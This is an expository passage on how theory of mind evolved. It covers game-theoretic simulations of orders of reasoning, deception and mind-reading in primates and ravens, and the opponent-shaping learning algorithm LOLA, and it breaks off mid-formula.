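Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, asked whether evolution could have limited human theory of mind even if thinking used no resources. Their simplest player, at order 0, attributes no beliefs to anyone and treats his opponent as a biased coin whose bias may drift. After each round he corrects his estimate by a fraction of his error, and the correction is larger when he is less certain. If he assumes that the bias never drifts, he responds to the opponent's average past choice. Mohlin calls such a player level 1, so order *k* here corresponds to level *k* + 1 in Mohlin's model of learning.

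An order-1 player assumes that her opponent is at order 0. She infers from her own past choices what he expects her to do, and predicts that he will respond to that. She does not know how quickly he learns or how erratically he chooses, so she estimates both from his behaviour. An order-2 player allows for an opponent at order 0 or order 1, predicts his choice in each case, and gives more weight to the prediction that fits his past choices better. A player at order *k* does the same for every order below *k*.

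All these players use the evidence as well as their assumptions allow and usually choose the action with the higher expected payoff. They all look just one move ahead and differ only in the opponents they can imagine. An order-1 player predicts a learner but does not try to steer him, so she is not a shaper.

### Hide-and-seek and the battle of the sexes

Devaine and colleagues paired orders 0 to 4 in every combination, simulated each pairing 500 times, and put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. They used two games. In hide-and-seek, which is zero-sum, the seeker wins if both players pick the same place and the hider wins otherwise. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one.

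In hide-and-seek, the higher-order player beats the lower-order one in every pairing. An order-0 player almost always mispredicts an order-1 player's next move. But the winning margin shrinks as the gap between the orders grows, so an order-4 player beats an order-0 player by less than an order-1 player does. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost. An order-4 player has to consider four kinds of opponent, each with an unknown learning speed and amount of randomness, which makes her predictions less accurate.

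In the battle of the sexes, players do better when their orders of theory of mind differ. Suppose that Ann prefers the beach and Ben the mountains, and both are at order 0. After a few days apart, each expects the other to insist and gives way, so Ann goes to the mountains and Ben to the beach. They can keep missing each other for a long time. Two order-1 players also fail to coordinate, because each expects the other to follow. In both pairings, players predict correctly only half the time.

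An order-1 player does well with a partner of any other order, and best with a deeper one. This is probably because she insists on her favourite option and the deeper partner foresees this and gives way, much as players gave way to Mohlin's level-2 players when levels were visible.

Two order-2 players also coordinate, but only because they misjudge each other. One concludes that her partner is at order 0 and the other that her partner is at order 1, so the first behaves like an order-1 player and the second like an order-2 player. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, two players of the same order almost always conclude that the other is one order below them, which is the highest order they can imagine.

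### What produces the limit

When every meeting is hide-and-seek, order 0 dies out first, then order 1, then order 2, until only order 4 remains. Order 4 wins because it is the highest order in the simulation, so the informational cost alone does not stop selection for higher orders. When every meeting is the battle of the sexes, order 0 disappears quickly and order 1 settles at a stable share. Order 2 then slowly displaces orders 3 and 4.

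Devaine and colleagues also varied the proportion of the two games. Above a certain share of cooperative meetings, the population ends up as a mixture of mostly orders 1 and 2. The longer each pair plays, the smaller that share needs to be. Order 0 survives only if pairs meet just once and so have nothing to learn from.

The limit seems to depend on both effects. Coordination keeps order 1 in the population, since an order-1 player gains from partners who give way to her. The informational cost makes order 2 the best at beating order 1 in the competitive meetings. Suppose, for illustration, that a player wins 10 points in hide-and-seek from an opponent one order below, 6 from an opponent two orders below, and none from an opponent of her own order. If three-quarters of the population is at order 1 and the rest at order 2, an order-2 player averages 7.5 and an order-3 player 7. If the two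 orders were equally common, the order-3 player would average 8 and the order-2 player 5.

The lower limit, which excludes order 0, looks more robust than the upper one. In the battle of the sexes, players at orders 2, 3 and 4 earn almost the same, so selection among them is slow. A small change to the payoffs or the learning rules might let order 3 survive.

Devaine and colleagues tested their result by adding two other types of player. Those who always play the Nash equilibrium never persist, and those who repeat actions that were rewarded persist only when games are very short. They also point out that theory of mind makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players at every order defect.

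### Giving credit to the right order

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij use simpler players, and one can follow their reasoning by hand. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013), a player holds one set of beliefs for each order of theory of mind, and a degree of confidence in every order above 0. Before choosing, she takes each order's prediction in turn and mixes it into her beliefs. If *b* is the probability she gives to an action and *c* her confidence in the order she is considering, the new probability is

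(1 − *c*) *b* + *c* for the action that this order predicts

(1 − *c*) *b* for every other action

In one of their examples, an order-1 player plays rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss −1. From her opponent's past choices, she expects rock with probability 50%, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An order-0 player with these beliefs would play paper. But she also believes that her opponent expects her to play rock with probability 40%, paper 50% and scissors 10%. In his place she would play paper, so she predicts that he will. Her confidence in this kind of prediction is 0.9, so she updates her beliefs to 5% rock, 93% paper and 2% scissors. She plays scissors and expects to earn 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88.

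After the round, she updates her confidence. With learning speed λ, it becomes (1 − λ)*c* + λ if the prediction was right and (1 − λ)*c* if it was wrong. If λ is 0.6 and the opponent did play paper, her confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.96.

Confidence in higher orders is harder to build. A player's confidence in order 2 rises only when order 2 predicts correctly and order 1 does not. If both predict paper and the opponent plays paper, confidence in order 2 does not rise. An order-2 player who meets a simple opponent therefore soon plays like an order-1 or order-0 player, and much of her gain from the extra order comes from this flexibility.

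De Weerd and colleagues tested such players in four competitive games: ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a five-action version in which each action loses to one other, a five-action version in which each action loses to two others, and a bidding game. In the bidding game, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and uses each once, so winning a round with the 5 leaves weaker tokens for later rounds. Order-1 and order-2 players clearly outperformed lower-order opponents in all four games. Order 3 brought only a limited further advantage.

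Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has only three actions, so at least two of the four predictions made by orders 0 to 3 must coincide. This limits what a third order can add, but it cannot be the whole explanation because the pattern also holds with five actions. Errors in the players' assumptions probably contribute. Each player assumes that the opponent learns at the same speed as she does, and a player at order 2 or above also assumes a confidence of 0.8 when she imagines an opponent who uses theory of mind. An order-3 player uses these assumptions at more stages of her reasoning than an order-2 player does.

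These simulations measure payoffs but do not model selection. In a competitive game, even a small advantage of order 3 over order 2 would let order 3 spread if deeper reasoning did not itself reduce fitness. Diminishing returns therefore stop selection for higher orders only where the advantage of another order is smaller than the fitness lost to the extra reasoning.

### Negotiation and unpredictable settings

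Players in a negotiation share some interests. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found that order-1 players made better trades than order-0 players. Order-2 players did better still because they allowed for the competing offers that others might make. Returns again diminished above order 2.

The second order can matter more than the first. In *Negotiating with other minds* (Verbrugge, Verheij and de Weerd, 2017), two players make alternating offers without knowing each other's preferences. Order 1 helped only a little, while order 2 helped a great deal. An order-1 player can infer something about her partner's preferences from the partner's offers, but only an order-2 player can consider what the partner will infer from hers.

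The gains also depend on how much the setting changes. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, simulated repeated bargaining in Colored Trails, a game in which players trade the coloured chips they need to cross a board. Theory of mind brought little benefit when the setting was highly predictable. Players without it struggled to predict others when more of the setting's visible features changed over time, and players with it scored higher.

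The 2013 model suggests why. In it, a player keeps separate beliefs for each situation, and what she sees in one changes only her beliefs about that one. If situations keep changing, an order-0 player has seldom seen the current one before, and so is in much the same position as Robalino and Robson's naive player, who has to learn each game separately. A player who can put herself in her partner's place can work out what he would want in a new situation. The changing situations leave the partner's way of thinking unchanged. If that also changed from one round to the next, a player using theory of mind would have nothing stable to learn.

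### Mistakes that favour optimists

Tom Lenaerts and his colleagues study players who cannot learn anything about an opponent. They use the pot-passing game mentioned earlier, which economists call the centipede game. In the standard version, two players alternate for three turns each, either taking the pot or passing it. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with every pass, and whoever takes it gets four-fifths of it. If nobody takes it, the pot reaches 32 and the first mover gets 25.6.

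In the 2025 paper by Saponara and colleagues, a player who does not reason aims for the largest sum she could get. She always passes as first mover and takes the pot on her last turn as second mover. Each step of reasoning is a best response to the level below, and it leads her to take the pot one turn earlier in one of the two roles.

| Level | As first mover, takes on | As second mover, takes on |
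|---|---|---|
| 0 | no turn | third turn |
| 1 | third turn | third turn |
| 2 | third turn | second turn |
| 3 | second turn | second turn |
| 4 | second turn | first turn |
| 5 | first turn | first turn |

At each step, the player deviates from the best response with probability ε. An unbiased player is equally likely to deviate to any other action. A positively biased player always deviates to taking the pot on a later turn, and a negatively biased player on an earlier one, if such a turn exists. The population also includes players who always take the pot at once, which is the equilibrium strategy.

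The payoffs explain the mixture of biased level-1 players and non-reasoners described earlier. Without mistakes, a level-1 player averages 9.6 against a non-reasoner and 4 against her own kind, while a non-reasoner averages 2.4 and 8. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reasoning takes over. With the value of ε that best fits one set of human data, 18.6%, the average payoffs to the row player become:

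| | Against a non-reasoner | Against a biased level-1 player |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoner | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Biased level-1 player | 8.7 | 5.0 |

Each type now does better when it is rare, as in Hawk-Dove. A biased player sometimes passes when she should take, and an opponent who also keeps passing benefits most from this. The two types balance when about 58% of players are biased reasoners, close to the 60% that Saponara and colleagues report. With these payoffs, the types coexist only if the error rate is between about 14% and one-third. Biased reasoners take over below that range, and non-reasoners take over above it.

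Bias helps because an unbiased player's mistakes usually end the game too early. With the same error rate, an unbiased level-1 player averages 8.3 against non-reasoners, while a biased one averages 8.7. The equilibrium player does far worse, since ending the game at the first chance earns 0.4 as first mover and at most 0.8 as second mover.

Mistakes also change the value of a second step of reasoning. A level-2 second mover usually takes the pot on her second turn, for 3.2. Waiting for her third turn would earn her 1.6 if a level-1 first mover took the pot in between, and 12.8 if the first mover mistakenly passed. Waiting earns about 3.7 on average with biased opponents and an error rate of 18.6%, but about 2.3 with an error rate of 6.2%. A level-2 player in this model imagines a single choice by her opponent and responds to it. Sometimes she imagines the mistaken pass, but she never weighs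 its payoff against its probability. At the higher error rate, she therefore usually takes the pot too early.

### Does the biased reasoner really take over?

Saponara and colleagues simulated a population of 100. When a player compares herself with another, she copies that player with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns and β is the strength of selection. At an error rate of 18.6%, biased level-1 players took over the whole population once β reached 0.4. At an error rate of 6.2%, biased players of various levels made up more than 60% of the population when β was 1 or more.

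The complete takeover depends on the assumption that new types appear so rarely that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives, which rules out a lasting mixture. When Saponara and colleagues tracked the mixture of biased reasoners and non-reasoners directly, the two coexisted at this error rate even under strong selection. The evidence that biased reasoners dominate is therefore stronger for lower error rates and longer games. When the game had eight steps instead of six, biased players were in the majority at error rates from 5% to 20%, but bias made almost no difference when the game had four steps.

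The fit to human behaviour is also looser than it might seem. Saponara and colleagues chose ε and β to match how two groups of people ended the six-step game:

| Data | Error rate | β | Share of biased level-1 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants, one game | 18.6% | 0.063 | about 51% |
| American participants, first of ten games | 6.2% | 0.032 | about 18% |

The estimated error rates differ by a factor of three, and the model matched the Japanese data considerably better. Selection is very weak in both cases. With β at 0.063, a player copies someone who earns 5 points more only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The human data therefore fall outside the range where biased reasoners take over.

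In *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, the 2024 study that preceded this one, players inherit a number of reasoning steps and a starting belief about when the game will end. Mistakes can move a player one step earlier or later. According to a summary by the same researchers in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers, level 2 was the most common at the parameters that best fitted the American data, and levels above 3 were the rarest. Most players began with an optimistic belief but took the pot earlier than that belief implied, because reasoning corrected part of their optimism.

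### What the lower orders can learn

These three lines of work differ on whether deeper theory of mind is an advantage, partly because their least sophisticated players differ. Devaine and colleagues consider an order-0 player who ignores the opponent and always plays the Nash equilibrium. Players of order 1 and above could then do no better than play the equilibrium themselves, so theory of mind would have no value. It has value in hide-and-seek because order-0 players learn, which makes them predictable to anyone who knows how they learn.

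Lower-order players can also learn so well that depth becomes unnecessary. In the battle of the sexes, a simple player who adapts to the other player is as good a partner as a deep one. In a predictable negotiation, an order-0 player can learn most of what she needs from past offers. Depth helps most between these extremes, where simple players react to what they see but cannot keep up with it.

Players do not learn during play in the centipede game. A player who reasons too deeply for her opponents cannot discover this and start to reason less deeply, as de Weerd's players do, so she keeps losing until imitation removes her type. Optimism partly makes up for this by bringing players closer to what their opponents actually do, but this happens over many rounds of imitation instead of within one encounter.

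In the two models with learning, a player can adjust downwards but not upwards. Devaine and colleagues note that one could also see an order-*k* player as someone able to reason without limit who is convinced that nobody else goes beyond order *k* − 1. She could then revise that conviction. Two equally deep players in hide-and-seek would have reason to, since each finds her opponent as deep as she can imagine, yet her predictions still fail. Selection would then act on how readily players revise their ceiling on others' depth, rather than on a fixed order.

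## Manipulation and mind-reading in animals

Learning makes a player predictable, and biologists described a similar problem in animals some years before Stahl wrote about smart players. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, used "mind-reading" to mean any prediction of what another animal will do next, whether or not the predictor has any idea of the other's thoughts.

A dog has to draw back its lips before it bites. A rival that retreats when it sees the bared teeth avoids injury, so selection favours rivals that do this. But once rivals retreat at the sight of teeth, a dog can drive them off by baring its teeth without intending to bite. The rival's sensitivity gives the dog what Krebs and Dawkins call "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". They add that manipulation can evolve without mind-reading, though mind-reading probably often comes first.

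If bluffing becomes common, rivals that wait for stronger evidence do better, and dogs then need a more convincing display. In an encyclopedia entry on honest signals, Hurd describes this as an arms race between manipulation and "sales resistance".

Resistance does not have to keep growing, however. Suppose an animal that flees from an alarm call loses 1 unit of feeding, and one that ignores a real predator loses 100. Fleeing is then better if more than 1% of alarms are genuine, so callers can lie most of the time. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, makes the general point that unreliable signals can persist when ignoring a true one is dangerous and responding to a false one does little harm. When the losses are closer together, receivers stop responding and the signal disappears.

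Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* summarises the argument that conflicting interests lead to ever more costly signals, while common interests lead to cheap ones, which Krebs and Dawkins called "conspiratorial whispers". A receiver that benefits from the message has no reason to resist it, so the sender has no reason to exaggerate the signal.

### Belle and Rock

In the early 1970s the psychologist Emil Menzel studied a group of young chimpanzees in a one-acre enclosure. He showed one of them where he had hidden food and then released the whole group. When the informed animal was a female called Belle and the dominant male, Rock, was absent, Belle led the others to the food and most of them got some. When Rock was present, he and Belle repeatedly changed tactics in response to each other.

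| What Belle did | How Rock replied |
|---|---|
| Uncovered the food | Attacked her and took all of it |
| Sat on the food until he left | Pushed her aside and searched where she had been sitting |
| Sat down before reaching the food | Searched a widening area around her |
| Sat far away and moved only when he looked elsewhere | Wandered off, then turned round as she was about to uncover the food |
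| Led him to a single piece of food and ran to the main pile | Ignored the single piece and kept watching her |

After Rock's last countermove, Belle threw tantrums. A few times she also led the group away from the food and doubled back while Rock was searching.

The same two animals changed their behaviour within a series of trials, so this escalation was not due to selection. Each new tactic worked against the other animal's previous one, as each level does in a Machiavellian game. But an animal can find a new tactic without reasoning about the other. Call (2001) cautiously describes Menzel's finding as a subordinate learning not to take hidden food in front of a dominant. Belle could have learned this because Rock attacked her whenever she took food in front of him. Leading him to a decoy is harder to explain that way, although she might have noticed by accident that he stopped to eat.

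Later experiments found behaviour like Belle's in other chimpanzees. When researchers let one chimpanzee watch another being shown the food, two pairs developed tactics and counter-tactics. In *Chimpanzee uses manipulative gaze cues to conceal and reveal information*, a subordinate female stopped walking towards valuable food and avoided looking at it while a dominant was searching. When less valuable food was also present, she often paused and looked back and forth between that food and the dominant, who frequently went to take it.

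### The social intelligence hypothesis

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that primates owe their intelligence to the difficulty of living with one another. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in a 1988 book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*. According to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, the hypothesis holds that selection for strategic thinking in larger or more intensely social groups produced big brains and sophisticated cognition.

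The main rival explanation in the 1980s was diet. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* describes it as the need to find fruit, which grows in scattered places and ripens at different times. Social competition could go on selecting for intelligence long after monkeys had become good at finding food, because other monkeys would also become harder to outwit, while fruit would not become harder to find.

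*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* objects that the hypothesis does not explain why primates live in close groups at all, since an animal that others constantly exploit would do better to leave. The Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, named after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, is a different version of the social hypothesis that avoids this problem. It traces cognitive evolution to the demands of working together towards joint goals (*The coevolution of cognition and sociality*).

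### Bursts and plateaus

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) tests whether social competition could produce large brains in a plausible time. It simulates a single group of about 50 to 150 individuals in which males compete for mates. Males occasionally invent social strategies, and others can learn them. Genes control two traits, learning ability (how easily a brain picks up a strategy) and cerebral capacity (how many strategies it can hold). Both traits reduce a child's chance of surviving, because large brains use energy and make birth more dangerous.

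Each strategy has a value between 0 and 1, and a male's cunning is the sum of the values of the strategies he knows. If he has Δ more than his opponent, he wins a contest with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/2))

Suppose a male knows four more average strategies than anyone else, so Δ is 2. He then wins 73% of his contests. In the default version of the model, a male who wins every contest has 10 mates. If we set the number of mates at 1 for a male who wins half his contests, the model's formula gives the male with four extra strategies about 3.5 mates.

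The simulations went through three phases. With realistic settings, neither learning ability nor capacity grew for the first 5,000 to 25,000 generations, because each is useless without the other and lowers survival on its own. One trait had to persist by chance until a mutation in the other appeared, and the two together had to last long enough for their owners to learn something. Both traits then grew rapidly, since individuals who could learn more strategies than their rivals had more children. Growth stopped after another 5,000 to 10,000 generations.

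Gavrilets and Vose attribute the plateau to the costs of large brains. This explanation fits the result for learning ability, which settled at about a third of its maximum. Capacity, however, came close to the model's limit of 64 strategies. It averaged 57.0 if the most successful male could have 20 mates, 54.5 if he could have 10, and 47.5 if he could have 5. A higher limit might therefore have allowed further growth.

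At the middle of these three settings, the survival formula implies that about one child in ten dies because of its large brain. On average, the males gain nothing in return, because each contest has one winner and one loser no matter how cunning both are.

The simulated males also acquired many strategies but not deeper ones. Complex strategies benefited the males who knew them more than simple ones did, but simple ones spread faster, so the strategies in the population became simpler over time. The model includes no mind-reading and no strategy that defeats another. It supports runaway growth in social skill, not in the order of theory of mind. Gavrilets and Vose present it as a check on whether the hypothesis is plausible and do not try to explain why such growth happened only in the human line.

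McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, let players' brains evolve as small artificial neural networks. The players faced a Prisoner's Dilemma or a snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove. Selection for good decisions in these games favoured greater intelligence, and intelligent strategies in turn selected for still more intelligence.

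### Why cooperation attracts deceivers

Belle deceived a rival who would otherwise have robbed her. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, study the opposite case, in which deceivers exploit animals willing to help. Cooperation often survives because individuals help only those who help in return, but an animal that can hide its cheating gets help without returning it.

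Their model has three types. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Honest defectors never help and do nothing to hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they spend *d* on hiding the fact. Help is worth *b* to the receiver and costs the giver *c*. Cooperators mistakenly help an honest defector in a share *s* of their meetings. A deceiver fools them with probability *q*, so they help it in a share *q* + *s* − *qs*. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the shares of cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors, the average payoffs are:

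- Cooperator: (*b* − *c*)*x* − *c*(*q* + *s* − *qs*)*y* − *csz*
- Deceiver: *b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*)*x* − *d*
- Honest defector: *bsx*

Suppose *b* is 1.5, *c* is 0.5, *s* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.1. In a population of cooperators, everyone earns 1 and an honest defector earns only 0.3, so honest defectors cannot invade. If *q* is 0.5, a deceiver earns 0.8 and cannot invade either. If *q* is 0.8, a deceiver earns 1.16 and deceivers take over. But once everyone is a deceiver, there is nobody left to fool and each of them loses 0.1. Honest defectors earn 0, so they replace the deceivers, leaving a population with neither cooperation nor deception.

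Deceivers and cooperators can coexist if cooperators become better at detecting deception as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson assume that *q* equals 1 minus the deceivers' share. With the numbers above, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Everyone earns 0.35, while an honest defector would earn 0.15. Making deception easier increases the number of deceivers, but if *d* falls below 0.05, honest defectors take over again. Deception therefore persists only if it is neither too difficult nor too easy and its victims learn to detect it.

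### When the slower partner gains

Partners also have conflicting interests over how to share the benefits of cooperation. Some ants protect the caterpillars of lycaenid butterflies from parasites, and the caterpillars feed them a sugary secretion. Both species gain, but the caterpillars would benefit from providing less food and the ants from getting more.

In an arms race between enemies, we expect the species that evolves faster to have the advantage. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that in a partnership the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get more of the benefits.

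Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, restate the game as one in which members of each species either insist on their preferred terms or give way. If only one insists, it earns 2 and the other earns 1. If both insist, they earn nothing. If both give way, each earns *k*, which is less than 2.

If *k* is 1.5, insisting does better than giving way only if less than a third of the other species insists. If more than a third of each species insists, both begin to give way, and the faster-evolving one falls below a third first. Insisting is then better for the slower species, so it starts to insist more, and the faster species continues to give way. If all starting points are equally likely and both species evolve at the same speed, each gets its preferred terms half the time. A species that evolves far more slowly than its partner gets them two-thirds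 of the time.

The effect depends on *k*. If *k* is 0.5, insisting is the better strategy as long as less than 60% of the other side insists. If both sides start below 60%, both species become more insistent, and the faster one passes 60% first and forces the other to give way. The slower species has the advantage if both sides start above 60%, but such starting points are less common. A very slow species therefore gets its preferred terms only 40% of the time.

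Veller and colleagues add chance and rare mutations, which occasionally move a pair of species from one arrangement to the other. Over very long periods the results reverse. Weaker selection on a species helps it when *k* is small and hurts it when *k* is large. Generation time and mutation rate make no difference. Between enemies, faster evolution remains an advantage, whatever its cause.

The Red King effect resembles the dumb Hawk's commitment advantage, but it does not imply that species evolve to be slow. Carl Bergstrom said in the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) that he did not expect selection to favour slowness. Selection acts on individuals, and an ant that accepts less food when no more is available does better than one that keeps refusing it.

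### Deception, brains and group life

In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), Byrne and Nadia Corp tested the Machiavellian hypothesis by comparing rates of deception across species. They used a catalogue that Byrne and Whiten had compiled by asking primate researchers for every case in which an animal had used normal behaviour in a way likely to mislead another, to its own advantage. They found that species with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, deceived more often. The sample was only 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*.

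McNally and Jackson extended the catalogue with later reports and compared 24 species. They scored each from 0 to 3 according to whether its members form coalitions, share food and care for each other's young. They also controlled for neocortex size, how closely the species are related and the number of papers published on each. More cooperative species deceived more often, both in free-ranging animals (p = 0.010) and when the data included captive ones (p = 0.005). Neocortex size no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.20 and 0.93).

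Neither result is strong evidence. The records are mostly anecdotes, and researchers who expect apes to be cunning may see more cunning in them. A score of 0 to 3 is also a crude measure of cooperation. McNally and Jackson call their analysis initial support for their hypothesis. It cannot show whether cooperation led to deception or some third factor led to both.

Evidence on group size is just as mixed. Across 130 primate species, those with larger brains tend to live in larger groups (correlation 0.62). But Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham compared more than 140 species in 2017 and found that, after allowing for body size and ancestry, diet predicted brain size and several measures of social life did not. Their result concerns why brains grew, but a brain that evolved to find fruit could still help an animal deceive others.

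MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, ran behavioural tests on 96 animals from six lemur species. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social task but not on a nonsocial one. This suggests that group life can improve particular social skills without raising general intelligence.

### Do animals know what others see?

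Early laboratory tests of theory of mind in chimpanzees mostly gave negative results. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) point out that nearly all of these tests required the animal to cooperate with a human, for example by interpreting a pointing finger. Many of the promising observations from the wild involved competition with other members of the species.

Brian Hare and his colleagues had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food, one in the open and one that only the subordinate could see. Subordinates more often went for the piece that was hidden from the dominant. In later experiments they also took account of whether the dominant had watched the food being hidden, and they behaved differently when a new dominant who had not watched replaced the first. But when there were two hidden pieces and the dominant had seen only one of them, the subordinates did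 not choose consistently.

Other primates did worse in tests like the first one. Krachun (2009) reports that capuchin monkeys gave no sign of knowing what a dominant could see. Marmosets preferred the food behind a barrier but did not understand that a barrier blocks a human's view.

Critics argue that even the successful animals need not understand sight. A subordinate could learn to avoid food that a dominant has been facing, just as Belle learned to avoid uncovering food near Rock. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also challenged the original chimpanzee result in 2002.

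In an experiment published in 2016, Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner tried to exclude such rules by testing ravens, which guard their hidden food more carefully when others are watching. The researchers first let the ravens look through a peephole. Later, the ravens hid food while they heard recordings of another raven in the next room. If the peephole was open, they guarded their food as if a rival were watching, although none was in sight, so they could not have been reacting to a visible gaze. A critic can still say that the birds learned to associate the open peephole with being near a rival, but that explanation requires more assumptions than the one for the chimpanzees.

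Tests of whether animals recognise false beliefs are even more contentious. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, macaques, chimpanzees and orangutans have passed such tests, but it remains controversial whether any non-human animal has theory of mind. In another test, where the contents of a container changed, chimpanzees failed, while children improved between the ages of three and a half and four and a half.

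### Seven species play hide-and-seek

In *Reading wild minds*, Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) looked for the learning rule that best explains an animal's choices, instead of asking whether the animal has theory of mind. They tested 39 animals from seven species: lemurs, two kinds of macaque, mangabeys, orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees. A familiar keeper hid a piece of fruit in one hand and the animal chose a hand, 60 times per session. A computer told the keeper which hand to use. In the control condition, it picked one hand 65% of the time. In the other two conditions, it used an order-0 or order-1 learner from the team's earlier simulations to try to keep the fruit from the animal.

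The animals did well in the control condition but lost to both learners. People who played the same game beat both. Species with larger brains did slightly worse overall, so the number of wins was a poor measure of sophistication. Devaine and colleagues therefore fitted ten learning rules to each animal's sequence of choices. Six of the rules included at least a simple form of theory of mind, and the estimated probability that a species used one of these six ranged from 25% for mangabeys to 81% for chimpanzees.

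These estimates rose with brain volume (a correlation of 0.75, p = 0.03) but not with social group size (−0.22, p = 0.69). The comparison was possible because, unlike in primates generally, brain volume and group size are not closely related in these seven species.

The apes' choices best fitted a rule called influence learning. A player using this rule notices how the other player responds to his actions but does not imagine that the other player has beliefs about him. Most monkeys and lemurs seemed to repeat whatever had earned them fruit. In the team's earlier experiment with people, about 59% behaved as order-2 players and 26% as order-1.

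The apes also seemed to treat the keeper as a partner, which is understandable since he fed them every day. They repeated their own choices as if to help him find the right hand, so the experiment may not have measured how they treat a rival. With only seven species and about five animals in each, a few unusual animals could also easily change the result. Dividing the species by brain size separates the apes from all the others, so any apparent effect of brain volume may be due to something else that apes have in common.

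### Escalation, cycles and brain size

Arms races between species can escalate or cycle. In Veller and colleagues' model of a parasite and its host, the parasite does well until the host switches defence, the parasite then switches attack, and eventually both return to their original strategies. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, find evidence in nature of both cycles and continued change in one direction, often at the same time. Species can cycle between a few habits without becoming more intelligent. Selection favours deeper mind-reading only if an animal benefits from foreseeing the next switch.

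The evidence on social intelligence fits bursts of growth followed by stalls better than it fits endless escalation. Gavrilets and Vose note that human brains grew rapidly over a couple of hundred thousand years, then stabilised or even shrank slightly in the last 35,000 to 50,000. Their model produces this pattern, and its predicted growth phase of 125,000 to 250,000 years, at 25 years per generation, is about the right length. But diet, climate or cooperation might have produced the same pattern, and fossils show the size of brains but not how they were used.

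Energy use probably affects both when a burst of brain growth starts and how far it goes. Brains use so much energy that a slightly larger one has to bring some advantage immediately. In the model, each new ability reduces survival until the other appears, which can delay the start for thousands of generations. Energy use also limits how large brains can grow, but the limit depends on the rewards, since the simulated brains grew larger when success in contests brought more mates. Chimpanzees also compete with clever rivals for food and rank, but this has not been enough to take them as far as attributing beliefs to an opponent, at least in the reasoning that Devaine and colleagues could detect.

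## What a second order of learning awareness earns

The apes in the fruit experiment seemed to notice how the keeper responded to their choices. Nobody can give an ape a further order of awareness and see whether it does better, but researchers can do this with learning algorithms. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA and tested whether a learner that expects to meet LOLA earns more than LOLA itself. If it did, and if a third order beat the second, selection among learning algorithms could keep favouring higher orders of awareness.

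### From naive learning to LOLA

A naive learner adjusts its policy in small steps, each in the direction that would raise its payoff if the other player stayed the same. Let *x* be its policy and *y* the other player's, each treated as a single number. Let V be its own payoff and W the other's. The naive step is

Δ*x* = δ ∂V/∂*x*

The derivative ∂V/∂*x* measures how fast V rises as *x* increases, and the learning rate δ sets the size of the step.

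A LOLA learner expects the other player to take a naive step as well. It predicts that *y* will change by η ∂W/∂*y*, where η is the learning rate it assumes the other has, and it tries to raise the payoff it will earn after this change. Its own step becomes

Δ*x* = δ ∂V/∂*x* + δη (∂V/∂*y*)(∂²W/∂*x*∂*y*)

The first term is the naive step and the second is the steering term. In the steering term, ∂V/∂*y* measures how much the learner gains if *y* increases, and ∂²W/∂*x*∂*y* measures how much a change in *x* alters the other learner's next step. The full calculation also contains an anticipation term, which adapts the learner to where the other is heading without influencing it. Foerster and colleagues left this term out to concentrate on steering.

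*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) illustrates the effect with an ultimatum game. A proposer has $10 and offers either $5 or $2 to a responder, who always accepts $5 but may reject $2, leaving both with nothing. Suppose the proposer makes the fair offer half the time, the responder accepts the unfair one half the time, and both adjust these probabilities directly. A naive responder's derivative is +1, because $2 is better than nothing, so it starts to accept more often. A LOLA responder's derivative also includes the steering term. In that term, ∂V/∂*y* is 4, because the responder earns 5 from a fair offer and 1 on average from an unfair one. The other factor is −8, because unfair offers become more profitable for the proposer the more often the responder accepts them. The steering term therefore adds −32η to the derivative, and a LOLA responder starts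 to reject more often if η is above 1/32.

### Assuming a LOLA opponent

A second-order learner makes the same calculation but expects a LOLA step instead of a naive one. If it assumes that the other uses η for both learning rates, it predicts that *y* will change by

Δ*y* = η ∂W/∂*y* + η² (∂W/∂*x*)(∂²V/∂*x*∂*y*)

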